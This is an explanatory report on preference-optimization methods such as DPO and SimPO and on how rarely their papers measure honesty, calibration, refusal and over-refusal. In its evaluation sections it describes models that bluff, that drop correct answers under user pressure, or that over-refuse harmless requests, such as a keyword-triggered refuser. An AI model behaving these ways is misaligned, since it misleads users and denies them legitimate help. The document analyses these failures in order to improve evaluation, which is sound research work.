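# Why preference optimization papers rarely report honesty, refusal or safety outcomes

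## What is preference optimization, and what would measuring honesty, refusal and safety involve?

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better one. Developers use it late in building a chat assistant, once the model can already write fluently and follow instructions. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), dates from 2023 and has many variants.

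Papers that propose a new variant of preference optimization mostly judge it by its win rate, the share of prompts on which another language model rates the trained model's answer above a fixed baseline model's answer. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether training has also changed the model's honesty or its readiness to help with a dangerous request.

### From imitation to preference pairs

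A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to imitate example answers to instructions. The preference stage then selects among the responses the model can write. This stage is partly motivated by truthfulness. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, a good model should know of it without asserting it in half of its answers.

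In the standard recipe, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and a person picks one. Many later papers replace the person with a language model. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built UltraFeedback, a public dataset that many preference optimization methods train on. They collected 63,967 prompts, drew four answers to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

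### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

To learn from picks, a method needs some assumption about how picks arise. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each answer a hidden score and lets the gap between two scores set the odds:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $\succ$ means "beats", $r(x,y)$ is a hidden score called the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is one point higher wins 73% of the time. The reward is a single number that combines accuracy, tone, length and anything else an annotator cares about.

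Before DPO, the usual route was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fitted a separate reward model to the picks, then trained the language model to earn a high reward while paying a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best possible model under this objective has a known form: its probability for an answer is the SFT model's probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

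$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model. It rests on each answer's log-ratio, $h(y)$, which records how far training has moved the answer's log-probability:

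$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For one comparison, the DPO loss is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset of comparisons. The chosen answer is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss penalises moving away from the reference model.

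### A worked example: which answer, never why

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes a useful example of a chosen and a rejected answer. The prompt asks how most commuters travel in Southampton. The chosen answer acknowledges a lack of current data and says buses have historically been the most popular option. The rejected answer states that 55% of commuters drive, 23% take public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures the model may have made up.

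In an invented example, the reference model assigns the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −42, and partway through training the model being trained assigns them −38 and −45. The chosen answer's log-ratio is then +2, the rejected answer's is −3, and the gap is 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for this pair is $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.47$, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

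The only part of an annotator's judgement that enters the calculation is which answer they preferred. Suppose three annotators pick the same answer, one because it admits ignorance, another because they find percentages dull, and a third because it is longer. All three produce the same triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, so the loss is 0.47 each time and the update is the same, raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one. Swapping the label raises the loss to 0.97.

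A single preference pair doesn't reliably train a model to be more or less honest, but a large set of pairs can. Training will favour candour if the preferred answers are candid across thousands of prompts, or confidence if they are confident. The loss can be equally low in both cases, so it doesn't measure honesty.

Recording the reasons does not help if a later step discards them. In another invented example, two answers have UltraFeedback-style scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, in that order. Answer A gets 5, 3, 3 and 5, and answer B gets 4, 4, 4 and 3. Averaging the four scores, as Cui and colleagues did for one of their reward models, puts A ahead by 4.0 to 3.75. A becomes the chosen answer, so training moves the model towards the less truthful and less honest answer.

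### What the variants change

Four variants recur in this literature.

- IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed so that the gap between the two log-ratios settles at a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a constant that plays the part of $\beta$.
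- KTO needs no pairs, because Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single answers with a "good" or "bad" label and measure each against a shared reference point, an idea from the psychology of gains and losses.
- ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in *ORPO* (2024), adds to the ordinary SFT loss a penalty that grows with the odds of the rejected answer, and so does without both the reference model and the separate SFT stage.
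- SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, with no reference model, and Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also add a margin by which the chosen answer has to win.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates the worry behind IPO, that DPO lacks a source of restraint and can drift towards giving one fixed answer. In the Southampton example, with $\tau = 0.1$, the IPO target is a gap of 5. The model has reached it, so the IPO loss is zero and training on that pair stops, whereas DPO would go on widening the gap. The methods differ in how hard and how far they push the model, but the label still contains as little information as before. KTO's label contains even less, because it no longer records what the answer was better than.

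### One round of self-play

Self-play methods have the model write its own training answers, over several rounds. They differ mainly in who or what marks the winner.

SPIN, the method of Chen and colleagues, creates preference pairs without anyone comparing answers. In each round, the current model writes a new answer to each prompt from the SFT dataset. The dataset's own answer automatically counts as chosen and the model's as rejected. Training then uses a loss of the same form as DPO's, with the current model as the reference, and the updated model writes the rejected answers for the next round. Chen and colleagues describe the target answers as human, but in their experiments the prompts and answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models generated. After one round, their model no longer invented percentages for Southampton and began its answer by admitting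 that it lacked recent statistics. This may be a gain in honesty, but it is a single example, and a model could learn the phrase without learning when it applies.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) have the model grade its own answers. The current model writes four answers to each new prompt, then uses a grading prompt to score each answer from 0 to 5 three times, and the three scores are averaged. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair unless their scores tie, and DPO on these pairs produces the next model. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the next used 6,942. The grading prompt awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. No point depends explicitly on whether the answer is true, admits uncertainty or declines a harmful request, and a flat refusal would be unlikely to earn the points for coverage and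 usefulness. The prompt also includes an instruction to use web search as necessary, which Yuan and colleagues note their model could not do.

SPPO uses an outside marker. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, take about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round, without the accompanying answers or scores, and sample five new answers to each. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares the five with one another. From those comparisons comes an estimate $\hat P$ of how often each answer beats the current model's typical answer. The highest- and lowest-ranked answers go into training, where each contributes the loss

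$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2,$$

with $\pi_t$ the model at the start of the round and $\eta$ a constant that scales the step. An answer that wins exactly half its comparisons keeps its probability, one that wins more gains, and one that wins less loses. A recent successor, *S-SPPO* (2026), mainly changes this objective, adjusting the strength of each preference by how similar in meaning the two answers are.

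The part of UltraFeedback most relevant here is GPT-4's separate scores for honesty and truthfulness, but SPPO's training does not use them. Neither do half of the experiments in *SimPO*, in which Meng and colleagues regenerated the answers and had PairRM rank them.

Automatic preference judgments can also determine which version of a model researchers keep. Wu and colleagues chose their training settings by PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers with the previous checkpoint's. Either method would have eliminated a slightly less preferred but more candid version before any final test.

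### How the win-rate benchmarks produce their scores

Three benchmarks dominate the final tests. Each consists of a fixed list of open-ended prompts and a strong model as judge.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Raw and length-controlled win rate |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Average grade from 1 to 10 |

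The opponent in Arena-Hard is GPT-4-0314, an early release of GPT-4 that scores well below GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

The 805 AlpacaEval prompts resemble what people typed into a public demo of an early chatbot. For each prompt, the judge receives the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, times 100, so a model that matches the opponent scores 50.

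Judges favour long answers, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for this with a regression. They predict each verdict as

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh(\Delta / s) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The terms $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the general quality of the tested model and the baseline. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the verdict. $\gamma_x$ measures how hard prompt $x$ is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ terms let that difficulty affect the two models differently. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging the predictions over all prompts gives the length-controlled win rate. When one GPT-4 version was told to be concise or to be detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate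 ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Arena-Hard uses the same kind of head-to-head comparison on harder, mostly technical problems. MT-Bench uses multi-turn conversations in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and role-play, and the judge grades each answer individually, without comparing it to another model's.

Unlike truth and candour, length is easy to count, so a regression can remove its effect afterwards. Even when a judge's instructions mention harm, the judge gives a single verdict. Ethayarajh and colleagues had GPT-4 weigh helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together, so the resulting win rate doesn't show how much each contributed to a gain.

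### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness is whether a model's statements are true. Testing it requires questions with reliable reference answers and a grader who compares the model's answers with them. For long answers, the grader has to split the text into separate claims and check each one. The test also has to count non-answers, because a model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements but is useless. The share of true answers should therefore be reported with the share of informative answers.

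Honesty is whether a model's statements match what it has reason to believe, including admitting when it does not know. It differs from truthfulness, which is whether the statements are true. A model is honest but untruthful when it repeats a false date from its training text, and truthful but not honest when it presents a correct guess as settled fact.

An honesty test therefore needs two measurements, while a truthfulness test needs one. The tester first estimates what the model "believes", for example by asking a neutral question about the capital of Australia twenty times. Suppose the model answers Canberra nineteen times. The tester then asks again under pressure, such as from a user who insists that the capital is Sydney. If the model now answers Sydney, it has contradicted its own best estimate. With only an answer key, the tester would see an error but couldn't tell whether the model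 lacked the knowledge or abandoned it. To test whether the model admits ignorance, the tester also has to include questions it cannot answer, and check whether it says "I don't know" more often on those than on the ones it gets right.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Measuring calibration requires questions with known answers and a confidence figure for each answer the model gives. That figure can come from the model's token probabilities or from a percentage the model states. The two can disagree, so researchers should report which one they used.

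The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the fraction of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its average confidence is 0.9 and it gets 42 right, which is 70%. On the other 40 its average confidence is 0.6 and it gets 24 right, which is 60%. Then

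$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.7 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.6 - 0.6| = 0.12.$$

Accuracy does not measure calibration, since another model could get the same 66 questions right with an ECE of zero. A low ECE does not make a model useful either. A model that attached 66% confidence to every answer would have an ECE of zero here, but its confidence would not help anyone tell which answers to doubt. ECE also depends on the number of bins, so papers that compare models need to keep the number of bins fixed.

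### Refusal and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Measuring it requires a set of harmful requests, and general chat prompts are a poor substitute. Suppose five of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts were harmful. If a model went from declining all five to complying with all five, its win rate would change by at most 0.6 points, which is less than the usual gap between two competing methods. The win rate would rise if the judge rated the fuller answers higher.

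Searching for "I'm sorry" is an unreliable way to count refusals, because some answers apologise and then give the instructions anyway, while others agree to help but contain nothing usable. A model's answers to the same prompt also vary, so it is worth sampling several. Refusal is only part of safety, and measuring how bad the failures are requires rating the content of the answers that get through.

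Over-refusal is declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen process on a computer. A tester needs both harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, as four imaginary models show.

| Model's behaviour | Harmful requests declined | Harmless lookalikes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% |
| Declines everything | 100% | 100% |
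| Declines whenever a word like "kill" appears | 95% | 90% |
| Responds to what the request is for | 95% | 4% |

The model that declines everything comes first on harmful prompts, where the last two tie, but the model that answers everything comes first on lookalikes. Both columns are therefore needed to identify the model anyone would want. Ordinary harmless prompts could not replace the lookalikes. Requests for recipes or cover letters rarely contain the trigger words, so the word-matching model would answer nearly all of them and its over-refusal would go unnoticed.

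## Which behaviours do these papers report?

All seven general-purpose method papers in a sample from 2023 to 2025 report win rates. Four also report a score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. None includes a measurement of calibration or over-refusal. Two include tests of how models answer harmful requests, but the researchers ran these on separate models that they had trained on safety data. None of the seven papers lists a harmful-request test for the models behind its headline win rates.

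### The sample

Four of the papers are from 2023 and 2024. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) uses DPO to turn Mistral-7B, a small open model, into a chat assistant without human labels. *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) samples sixteen answers to each prompt and keeps the pairs whose reward-model scores differ enough. The other two are the SimPO paper by Meng and colleagues and the work on self-rewarding models by Yuan and colleagues.

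Three papers date from 2025. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues) proposes POET, which cuts both answers in a pair to the length of the shorter one before training. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) proposes MetaAPO, which adds a small network that selects which prompts need fresh answers from the model being trained. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (Li, Yin and colleagues) proposes AAO, which gives less weight to words that have a close match in the other answer.

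This is a hand-picked sample of well-known and recent methods, so it cannot be used to estimate a reporting rate for the field. AAO is included as a known exception because it reports safety tests, which raises the count for harmful requests. None of the papers first appeared in 2026. The sample omits the papers that introduced DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO, although Meng and colleagues compare all four methods with SimPO. The seven teams also did not choose their tests independently. Li and colleagues follow Zephyr's training procedure, and Xiao and colleagues reuse the preference data, hyperparameters and most of the benchmarks from the SimPO paper.

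In the table, "yes" means that the paper lists such a test among its evaluations, and "no" means that it does not. Capability tests are exams with fixed answers in subjects such as science, mathematics and common sense.

| Paper | Method | Win rate | Capability tests | TruthfulQA | Other honesty or calibration test | Harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunstall and colleagues | Zephyr (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
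| Yuan and colleagues | Self-Rewarding (2024) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Khaki and colleagues | RS-DPO (2024) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Meng and colleagues | SimPO (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | POET (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | On separate models | No |
| Yang and colleagues | MetaAPO (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | AAO (2025) | Yes | No | No | No | On separate models | No |
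| **Total** | | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

These totals show that the papers report truthfulness more often than "rarely" suggests, if a TruthfulQA score counts. The same is true of harmful requests in the 2025 papers, since two of the three include a test. The papers as a whole report calibration and over-refusal even less often than "rarely" suggests.

The missing results are at odds with the goals these teams state. Meng, Xiao and Yang, each writing with colleagues, open their papers by saying that alignment should make models helpful, honest and harmless. Khaki and colleagues want a "more helpful and harmless model", and Yuan and colleagues list the ability to write a "helpful (and harmless) response" as one of two skills their model should have. Tunstall and colleagues signed their paper as the "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy" team of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Yet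 most of these teams don't measure harmlessness at all, though they measure helpfulness in several ways.

### Win rates: new judges, familiar prompts

All seven teams use some version of AlpacaEval, and six also use MT-Bench. Of the two teams that used the original AlpacaEval, Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that its questions are "mostly focused on helpfulness", and Khaki and colleagues say much the same of the 300 they used.

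Some papers added human evaluation. Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, with three of them voting blind on each pair. Meng and colleagues entered their best model in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and it rose from 36th place to 25th. These results are useful evidence that the gains are not merely a quirk of GPT-4's judging. But the voters, like the LLM judge, only chose the better answer, so their votes cannot fill any of the empty columns.

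All three teams with 2025 papers revised their evaluations by replacing the judge. Li and colleagues use GPT-4.1 for AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. Yang and colleagues use GPT-4o, and also use an earlier release of it as the opponent on AlpacaEval 2. Xiao and colleagues switched to DeepSeek-V3 after checking that it was reliable. It agreed with human annotators 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the official judge, at a thirty-sixth of the price. These teams were willing to work on measurement, but they worked on getting better or cheaper judgments on the same benchmarks.

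As a result, win rates are not comparable across papers. Three of the teams trained Mistral-7B with plain DPO on UltraFeedback, after supervised fine-tuning on the same dialogues. Their length-controlled win rates were 15.1% (Meng and colleagues), 12.9% (Xiao and colleagues) and 20.5% (Li and colleagues). Differences in training settings and the use of three different judges may each explain part of the spread. Readers can compare methods within one of these papers, but they can't infer from these win rates that Li's DPO model was better than Meng's.

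### What the capability tests caught

Five teams ran capability tests, mostly to check that preference training had not damaged the model's existing knowledge. These tests show how a behaviour can change while the win rate rises.

The clearest loss is in arithmetic. Meng and colleagues used SimPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 44.7%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 68.7% to 50.7%. DPO lowered the GSM8K score slightly further, to 49.8%, and a variant of DPO that penalises length lowered it to 43.9%. When the starting model was Mistral-7B, however, KTO and ORPO both raised the score by more than ten points.

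Meng and colleagues ran the test, so they could report the drop, suggest causes (the training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch in how the test formats its prompts) and point to a published remedy, which adds a supervised term to the loss. They could not have done this from win rates alone. The paper would not have shown a similar fall in refusal or calibration, because it did not measure either.

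More surprisingly, MetaAPO reports a decline in instruction-following, the ability AlpacaEval is meant to measure. IFEval tests this ability directly, using instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Yang and colleagues started from a Llama-3.1-8B model that scored 71.0 on IFEval. An online version of DPO, which trains on the model's own fresh answers, raised its length-controlled win rate with AlpacaEval's judge from 17.3% to 40.0% but lowered its IFEval score to 63.4. Training with MetaAPO lowered the IFEval score less, to 68.2.

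Yang and colleagues conclude that MetaAPO causes no significant loss on general tasks. This is a fair conclusion, because MetaAPO's average over six tests rose from 63.1 to 65.8, but more than half of that rise came from TruthfulQA.

The choice of comparison also matters. Xiao and colleagues write that POET does not increase the "alignment tax", meaning the general ability a model loses in preference training. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, had an average score of 68.8 before preference training, 64.3 after DPO and 65.0 after DPO with POET. The claim is correct, since POET did not add to the loss, but a developer deciding whether to do preference training at all would first compare the scores after training with the 68.8 before it.

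Yuan and colleagues come closest to a factual test outside TruthfulQA. One of their nine capability tests is Natural Questions, which asks for facts that people have searched for online. Between the first and third rounds of self-rewarding training, the score fell from 35.5 to 31.9, while the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% and the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. They describe the results on most of these tests as roughly similar to the baselines, which is reasonable for a drop of under four points, especially as the model scored only 25.3 before any fine-tuning. The score also doesn't separate wrong answers from admissions of ignorance, so the drop could reflect a model that had learned to bluff or one that had learned to say "I don't know". For this reason, the table counts Natural Questions as a capability test.

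### TruthfulQA arrives with the exam papers

Four teams report TruthfulQA results, but none as part of a study of honesty. They included the test because they adopted the set used by the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public Hugging Face ranking that combined TruthfulQA with several capability tests. Tunstall et al. used the set to check whether training had introduced "regressions on the base model's reasoning and truthfulness capabilities". Meng et al., Xiao et al. and Yang et al. each report the scores in an appendix, in a table of six tests and their average.

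Meng and colleagues tested nine methods on four starting models, and TruthfulQA scores rose in 33 of the 36 comparisons with the SFT model. The largest gain was KTO's on Mistral-7B, from 40.4 to 56.6. The three falls were all on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already scored 66.8, and the largest was 1.5 points. Meng and colleagues call the improvement surprising and guess that the preference data contains examples that emphasise truthfulness. Higher scores may not mean greater honesty, but Meng and colleagues gave this favourable result little emphasis, which counts against any claim that authors only leave out behaviours that get worse.

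In the table from Xiao and colleagues, the columns for the two instruction-tuned models are almost certainly out of order, and the numbers under "TruthfulQA" are probably scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct before preference training, the table gives 61.3 for MMLU, 78.8 for ARC (science questions) and 51.6 for HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). Meng and colleagues measured nearly the same three scores for that model, but on different benchmarks: 61.0 on ARC, 78.6 on HellaSwag and 51.7 on TruthfulQA.

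As labelled, the columns show DPO raising Gemma-2-9B's TruthfulQA score from 72.3 to 72.5. In the likely order, DPO lowered it from 60.1 to 57.9, and adding POET lowered it to 57.5. The drop is small and does not affect POET's main claims, but a similar swap in the AlpacaEval columns would have been easy to notice.

### No one checks whether the model admits ignorance

No paper in the sample reports any other honesty or calibration test. None measures a model's stated confidence, its responses to questions it cannot answer, or whether it abandons correct answers under pressure.

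One step in training Zephyr shows why this might matter. Tunstall and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on all of UltraChat, about 1.5 million dialogues. The resulting model prefaced answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the user only wanted to know how to clean a car. They therefore filtered the dialogues down to about 200,000 to focus on helpfulness and remove the unwanted responses.

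Filtering out needless disclaimers makes sense, but it could also remove some honest ones, such as an admission that the model has no current data. An honesty test before and after filtering would show whether this happened, but Tunstall and colleagues list none. The filtered dataset then became a standard starting point. Meng, Xiao, Li and their respective colleagues all used it to build the SFT models for some of their experiments. Four of the seven papers therefore rely partly on this filter, and nobody in the sample measured its effect on honesty.

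The effect may well be zero or even good, because users can't tell which disclaimers to take seriously when a model disclaims everything.

### Two safety tests, on different models

Of these papers, only AAO and POET report results for harmful requests. Both sets of results appear to favour the new method, but the details of the experiments limit what we can conclude from them.

Li and colleagues trained one set of models on UltraFeedback to measure win rates, and a second set on Anthropic-HH, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, to test safety. They gave the second set harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, to label each answer safe or unsafe. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base, 83.1% of answers were harmless after DPO and 91.3% after AAO.

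The AAO results table combines win rates and safety scores from different models in a single row, under one model name. A reader who looks only at the table would wrongly conclude that the same model won 40.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and gave harmless answers 91.3% of the time. The two models were trained on different preference data and, for the base models, with different supervised fine-tuning as well.

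Xiao and colleagues separate the two experiments further, putting them in different sections and tables. For the safety experiment, they trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset with safety labels, and always used the safer answer as the chosen one. They tested on AdvBench, again with a version of Llama Guard as the classifier.

| Starting model | Safe answers after DPO | Safe answers after DPO with POET |
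|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.2% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.3% | 87.3% |

Xiao and colleagues describe AdvBench as containing 500 harmful instructions, so the DPO version of Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to about 274 of them, even after training in which the safer answer won every comparison. POET cut the number to about 90. They explain the gain by noting that safe and unsafe answers usually differ in the first few words, where the model either declines or starts to comply. POET discards the end of the longer answer, which concentrates training on the openings.

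This mechanism is plausible, but it also suggests how the result could be misleading. A model that learns to open with a refusal may refuse too often, and Llama Guard would label every one of those refusals safe. Xiao and colleagues would have needed an over-refusal test, or at least a win rate for the safety-trained models, to rule this out. They report neither, nor do Li and colleagues.

Both experiments provide useful evidence that the new methods, POET and AAO, learn better than DPO from data in which people have marked the safer answer. But neither team put harmful requests to its UltraFeedback models, so the experiments don't show whether training for general quality changed how those models handle dangerous requests. Someone about to deploy a model trained on UltraFeedback would want to know that.

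The safety tables lack the starting models too. Xiao and colleagues include the SFT model, the model before preference training, in their win-rate table but not in their safety table, and Li and colleagues leave it out of both. So the 45.2% for DPO could be a large improvement on the SFT model or a deterioration. Adding this row would have taken little work, since the SFT model already existed and the test uses 500 prompts.

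Some of AAO's scores also do little to distinguish it from other methods. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, all nine methods that Li and colleagues compare score between 97.4% and 99.7%, and AAO comes first, half a point above DPO. A harder set of requests would better test whether that lead is real.

In effect, AAO and POET each combine a general-purpose paper with a short safety method paper. General-purpose papers train and test mainly for quality, while safety method papers train on safety comparisons and count harmful answers. AAO and POET test the models trained for quality only on quality and the models trained for safety only on safety, so neither paper shows whether improving one worsens the other. A tick in the harmful-request column therefore doesn't mean that the models trained for quality were tested for safety.

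### What the authors say about the omission

All four older papers acknowledge that something is missing, but in different places and with different explanations.

Tunstall and colleagues are the most direct about leaving out safety. They say in their introduction, as "an important caveat", that the work does not consider whether the model produces harmful outputs or gives illegal advice. They attribute this to the difficulty of achieving safety when all the training data comes from other models, because such synthetic data is hard to curate. This is a good reason not to train the model to be safe but a poor reason not to test it, since a test needs only a list of harmful requests and someone to read the answers. One such list, AdvBench, had been public for about three months when the Zephyr paper came out.

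Meng and colleagues discuss "Safety and honesty" in a paragraph of their limitations section, which is in an appendix. They write that SimPO does not explicitly consider either, call both crucial for real-world use, and recommend that later work add suitable constraints, data and benchmarks. They also write that UltraFeedback "primarily focuses on helpfulness". That description is fair for refusals, but it is odd given that GPT-4 scored every answer in the dataset separately for truthfulness and honesty.

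Meng and colleagues end the same paragraph more hopefully, taking SimPO's high TruthfulQA scores relative to other methods as a sign of its "potential for safety alignment". SimPO came first on both Llama models, second on Mistral-7B-Instruct and third on Mistral-7B. But TruthfulQA consists of factual questions, and a model can answer those well and still help someone build a weapon. The paper does not contain the evidence needed to infer safety from TruthfulQA scores.

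Yuan and colleagues mention safety twice in their limitations. They call their results preliminary, partly because safety evaluation remains to be done, and later describe it as a "clear further avenue of study". They propose having the model grade its answers for safety. Since the model gets better at judging answers with each round, they suggest it might also get better at catching unsafe ones, and later versions could then handle cases that earlier versions missed. In their experiments, the grading prompt gave no points for safety, and the improvement was in agreement with human rankings of general quality, from 78.7% of pairs to 81.7%.

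Khaki and colleagues reveal the most about how the choice arises. They acknowledge that their work focuses on helpfulness and that the findings may not generalise to "other objectives, such as harmlessness". One of their two preference datasets, Anthropic's, has a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part. They sampled about 10,300 comparisons from the helpfulness part and none from the harmlessness part. Suitable data was therefore available, but they had narrowed the objective before the first experiment, and the evaluation followed from that.

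In one of the 2025 papers, Yang and colleagues suggest extending their method to cover honesty and harmlessness. The method uses an extra network to give each training example a weight, which is higher when the model already agrees with the recorded preference. The network could instead give each example three relative weights, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The idea is attractive because it would preserve some of the information that a single preference label discards. They describe it in a few lines of the method section, and their main experiments use a single preference score.

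Li and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both tested safety, but neither group discusses the limits of those tests. Li and colleagues list two limitations, the need for a fuller theory and the possibility of a better formula for weighting words. Xiao and colleagues list one, that shortening the longer answer could reverse which of the two is better, for instance by cutting the decisive number from the end of a mathematical solution.

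## Is a TruthfulQA score evidence of honesty?

TruthfulQA is the only honesty-related test in any of the seven sampled papers. A rise in its score is reasonable evidence that a model has become less likely to repeat popular misconceptions. But it is poor evidence of honesty, because the test doesn't establish what a model believes and, in the version these papers use, the model doesn't write an answer.

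### 817 questions aimed at GPT-3

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 short questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and politics. The questions test for "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model produces because they are common in its training text. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, answered that you may develop arthritis.

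Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, leaving 437. They used that experience to write 380 more, which they did not test first. Checks by two outsiders suggested that 6% to 7% of the reference answers are disputable, although Lin and colleagues suspect some of the disagreements were the checkers' mistakes.

In the original test, the model writes a full sentence and a person marks it. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false. Because "No comment" meets that standard, the markers also recorded whether each answer was informative. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

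### Scores without answers

Marking by hand is expensive, so method papers use a multiple-choice version, in which the model does not actually choose anything. The tester takes every reference answer to a question and computes the probability that the model would write it. The score is the share of that probability that falls on the true answers:

$$s(q) = \frac{\sum_{a \in T} p(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in T} p(a \mid q) + \sum_{a \in F} p(a \mid q)}$$

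Here $q$ is the question, and $T$ and $F$ are its sets of true and false reference answers. In an invented example, a model assigns probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 to two true answers and 0.004 and 0.003 to two false ones, for a score of 30%. If training changes these probabilities to 0.004, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.001, the score doubles to 60%. All four answers remain very unlikely, and the model might write something else.

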